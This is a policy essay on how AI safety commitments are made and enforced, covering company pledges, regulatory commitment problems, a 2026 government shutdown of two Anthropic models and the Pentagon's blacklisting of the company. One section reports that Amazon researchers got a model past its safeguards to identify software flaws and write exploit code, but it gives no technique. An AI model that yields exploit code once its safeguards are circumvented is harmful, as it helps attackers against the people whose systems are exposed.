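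Companies have also made promises together. In 2023, 15 companies agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024). Nobody could fine a company for breaking these commitments, which included promises to have its models tested before release, protect them from theft, report their limits publicly and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

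Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures in 2025. The average company earned slightly more than half the available points, and OpenAI did best with 83%. The average score for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company may have good security that it does not describe in public, so these scores measure only the compliance that outsiders can see. But outsiders cannot punish a company for breaking a promise if they cannot check whether it kept the promise.

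At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise, and four more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that set the limits beyond which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic, so at most 12 of the 20 had kept the promise to publish one.

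No comparable count exists for the promise to stop. Anthropic had signed it too, but the Seoul agreement included no penalty for the company to face when it dropped its own pause pledge in 2026. In 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a model without timely safety information. Google denied this, and no independent body could settle the dispute.

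Safety grades suggest that signing the Seoul commitments does not reliably separate careful companies from careless ones. Two of the three companies that received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI and Mistral, had signed. Mistral objected that the index penalises developers of downloadable models, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses.

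The newest joint pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu reports that President Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

The accord could improve safeguards, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* concludes that it will not slow the race to develop AI, because it leaves each lab to decide how much of its effort to put into making AI more capable. In the paper's main example, three racing labs get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

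### Which promises became law?

The promises that lawmakers have turned into duties are mostly promises to publish. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all build on the companies' safety frameworks. Large developers have to write down how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The companies had also promised the White House they would work on marking AI-generated content, and the EU and California have since passed rules on it.

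California's SB 53 lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Even if the law had covered Anthropic's pause pledge, the company could have dropped it this way, and the state could have punished only a failure to explain the change.

The EU's code comes closest to the old promise, because developers that sign it agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. The developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so regulators have to decide whether those criteria are strict enough.

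## What if the rule-maker does not keep to its own rules?

Developers drop promises that become expensive, and governments can do the same. The calculations so far assume that a regulator announces its audits, fines and licences and then applies them as announced. Economists call this commitment. Commitment can fail because a rule that looked best in advance looks worse when it has to be applied, or because companies win over their regulators.

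Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed the problem of timing in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to live. It could announce that it will never build dams there. But once people have built houses, dams are worth their cost, so the government builds them. People foresee this, so they build the houses despite the announcement. The government makes a sensible decision at each step and still ends up with houses and dams that it did not want.

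An AI regulator would face the same temptation if it had threatened to withdraw a model that hospitals had come to rely on. A developer that expects the regulator to back down has less reason to install safeguards.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often get the regulation they want, which economists call regulatory capture. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five developers $100 million and benefit 100 million people by $10 each. The benefits are twice the costs, but each developer has good reason to spend millions fighting the rule, while few people would give up an afternoon to defend it for $10. As evidence, Stigler showed that in the 1930s American states tended to allow heavier trucks where more farmers owned trucks and where trucks competed less with railways. Capture need not involve bribes, since regulators also depend on companies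 for information and may hope to work for them later.

### When a firm expects exceptions

In the audit example, an expected penalty of 15 makes safeguards costing 10 worth buying. If the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the regulator will waive the fine, the expected penalty falls to 9 and the developer does not buy the safeguards.

Punishing the wrong firms has a similar effect. Suppose the government also imposes the fine on developers it dislikes, whether or not they comply, but fines nobody twice. A developer that expects to be fined anyway gains nothing from safeguards. If $w$ is the chance of a waiver and $a$ the chance of an arbitrary fine, compliance pays only when

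$$(1-w)(1-a)\,pF > c.$$

If $w$ and $a$ are both 20%, the left side is 9.6 and the developer stops investing in safeguards, though neither problem alone would have made it stop.

The developer might also find lobbying cheaper than the safeguards. If spending 4 on lobbying raised the chance of a waiver from zero to 80%, its expected cost would be 7, including 3 in expected fines, compared with 10 for the safeguards.

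### Two models go offline

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to let the government examine powerful new models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers could provide access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The scheme was voluntary, and the order stated that nothing in the section on the scheme authorised a mandatory licence or permit.

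A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few trusted organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity work. The American and British governments had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

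The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the directive most likely relied on a 2018 export-control law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters about chips bound for China, but had never used one to cut off foreigners everywhere from an AI model. The executive order had ruled out licensing only under its own section, so the government may not have broken its literal terms. But a developer that read the executive order on 2 June would hardly have expected to need a licence ten days later.

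The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, so shutting foreigners out of Fable could not have kept this ability from them.

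Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Both models came back on 1 July. Anthropic has promised the government earlier access to important new models and quick reports of serious misuse.

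### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

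*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI's cooperation was voluntary only in name, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center is left-leaning and often opposes the president, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

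Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October, the government told the group that it would withhold all 60 pages of the 30 relevant records. These include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). Protect Democracy had also asked for records that identify the framework's legal authority.

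### The case for discretion

The White House called the June order "a last resort" and said it had acted on a warning from a highly credible partner, according to the think tank CEPA. Anthropic replied that officials gave it no technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

A government may be right to act before it is sure. Suppose that leaving Fable online for two weeks carried a 5% chance of cyberattacks costing $20 billion, and that switching it off would cost $500 million. Switching it off would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it would be worthwhile even though 19 times in 20 there would have been no attack. The government can also restore service later, but it may be impossible to undo the theft of data or damage to systems.

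Lawmakers also can't foresee every danger. A rule written in 2025 would probably have missed many of the hacking abilities that worried officials in 2026. Another advantage of secret tests is that developers can't train their models to score just below a threshold they don't know. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model, and Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

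This is a good argument for emergency powers, but a weaker one for how the government used them. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it had already confirmed that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the abilities shown in the report that Anthropic believed had prompted the order. If so, the government could have learned a great deal by running the same test on other models before acting. Officials could also keep the test questions secret but publish who decides, how long a review may take and how a developer can object, none of which would help a hacker.

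Another problem is that the warning came from Amazon, which, as CEPA notes, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find flaws in one another's models, so their reports could help an understaffed regulator. But if one report can take a competitor's product off the market, companies also have a reason to exaggerate. There is no sign that Amazon did so, and it had money at stake in Anthropic's success. A regulator could guard against exaggeration by checking each report independently and running the same test on the reporting company's own model.

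HSF Kramer concludes that cooperating with the government may work better than suing it. Anthropic got its models back in 19 days without going to court. The advice is sensible for a single company, but if every developer follows it, courts will rarely decide what the government may demand. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to delay a release can extract concessions that have little to do with safety.

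### The Pentagon blacklists Anthropic

Anthropic was already in court over another dispute. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

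The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", or might use a different law to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implies that Claude is a danger to national security, although the second implies that it is essential.

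Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to end all business with it. Hegseth gave the Pentagon itself six months to switch to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026).

The Pentagon based its formal designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two different courts. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in San Francisco, and a federal appeals court in Washington heard the other.

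| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | San Francisco | Blocks the wider government ban while the case continues |
| 8 April | Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the other law |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Strikes down the ban and one designation as illegal |
| 25 September | Washington | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

In April, the Washington judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military during a conflict. But they thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and they agreed to hear the case quickly (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

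Lin found in August that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly reach into military systems. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose a much wider ban as punishment.

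A week later, Under Secretary Emil Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the other law was still in force.

The Washington court then upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. The majority accepted that Anthropic's restrictions could cause AI models to shut down during military operations, and it rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). It read the law as covering any supplier that could limit how a system works, whatever the supplier's motives. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law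 to cover only deliberate and deceptive sabotage. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

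### What did the exclusion reward?

The government says it punished a supplier that wanted a veto over military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them must decide how to fight wars. A company that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This concern is serious because an army cannot easily plan around software whose supplier might object halfway through an operation.

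Anthropic said the government punished it for being honest about Claude's limits. The company said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the military used the model. This weakens the claim that Anthropic could have stopped an operation, although a model might still refuse a task because of its training.

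A regulator normally wants developers to reveal what they know about their models' weaknesses. At the February meeting, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should keep such doubts to itself. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was central to the punishment, so the government could not easily argue that it objected only to the veto and not to the warning.

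A larger penalty also gives a developer more reason to drop its restrictions. If the Pentagon had only ended the agreement, Anthropic would have lost at most $200 million in revenue. The company says the designation cost it billions. A developer that values its restrictions at $500 million would keep them in the first case and drop them in the second. The wider ban therefore puts pressure on every developer that sells to the government or its contractors, including those with no part in the original dispute.

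The Pentagon can evidently accept some limits. Its agreement with OpenAI rules out deliberate domestic surveillance, though this may do little more than restate the law. Using the "supply chain risk" label as a bargaining tool also makes it less informative, because contractors can no longer tell whether the government has found a threat of sabotage or is in a dispute with a supplier.

### Postponed duties and political money

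The EU's difficulty has been leniency. Its AI Act was due to impose duties on high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2026, but the EU has postponed these to December 2027. It has also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts, from August 2027 to August 2028. This delay did not cover the powers over developers of general-purpose models.

There were good reasons to wait. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so was some of the European Commission's own guidance. But more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, and the delay gave them much of what they wanted.

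Suppose compliance costs $500,000 a month. A company that ignored the original deadline saved $8 million over the 16-month delay, while one that prepared on time spent that money earlier than it needed to. Companies may now expect another postponement in 2027 and put off their preparations again. If many are unready, enforcing the new deadline will be more disruptive and another delay more tempting, just as each new house on the flood plain strengthens the case for a dam.

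Companies are also spending heavily on politics. In 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying. In the United States, the political group Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group favours light national rules over state laws and has campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Meta had committed about $65 million to state elections by February 2026. These figures predate most of the 2026 campaign.

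The sums are large for politics but small for the AI industry. If state laws would cost AI companies $1 billion a year, spending $125 million pays off if it raises the chance of avoiding one year of those costs by more than 12.5 percentage points. The spending does not prove capture, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them.

On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards. Stigler's theory applies here too, since an established company may welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Anthropic denies it, and the laws it has supported mostly exempt small developers. It seems better to judge a proposed rule by whom it would bind and what it would prevent than by who paid to promote it.

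### Making a government keep its word

Published criteria make exceptions easier to see. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating ways around a model's safeguards. Scores would depend on how much new ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored low for new ability, since other models could already do the same things. A government could adopt such a scale and explain any departure from it. It should not leave the scale entirely to the companies, which would have an interest in low scores.

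A right of appeal helps only if appeals are decided quickly. The Washington court took 200 days to decide Anthropic's challenge, even on an accelerated schedule. The June order lasted only 18 days, so a challenge that slow would have done little for customers who had lost the models. Judges with access to classified evidence could review such an order within days. Congress would also have to tell them how closely to examine the government's reasons, because courts tend to defer on national security.

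Emergency orders could also expire automatically. When an American court issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, the order can usually last no more than 14 days, with one extension for good cause. If an order against an AI model lapsed after two weeks unless officials presented their evidence, the government could still act quickly on a credible warning but would have less power to use the order as leverage.

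Expiry dates suit emergency orders better than safety laws. Suppose safeguards cost 10 upfront and save a developer 4 a year in expected penalties. They pay for themselves if the law lasts three years but not if it lapses after two. A law that needs regular renewal also gives the industry repeated chances to weaken it. Legislators could instead set a fixed date to review the law and keep its duties in force unless they vote to change them, which would avoid much of both problems.

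An independent agency can make waivers less likely. Similarly, many governments leave interest rates to central banks because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before elections. An AI agency whose head served a fixed term would have less to gain from pleasing a president or punishing a critic, though this protection is weak if the president can dismiss the head at will. An agency independent of politicians could still be influenced by industry, so it would also need its own experts, secure funding and limits on staff leaving to work for the companies they regulated.

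Kydland and Prescott suggested another safeguard, a two-year delay before new economic rules take effect. Legislators would then have little to gain from changing a rule to escape a current problem. If the EU had been able to postpone a duty only by voting two years before the deadline, companies would have had to prepare for August 2026. But they would have had to prepare without finished standards, and two years would be far too long to wait to address a newly discovered danger. A workable law might therefore require a long delay before relaxing a duty but allow temporary restrictions at short notice, with a prompt hearing for the developer affected.
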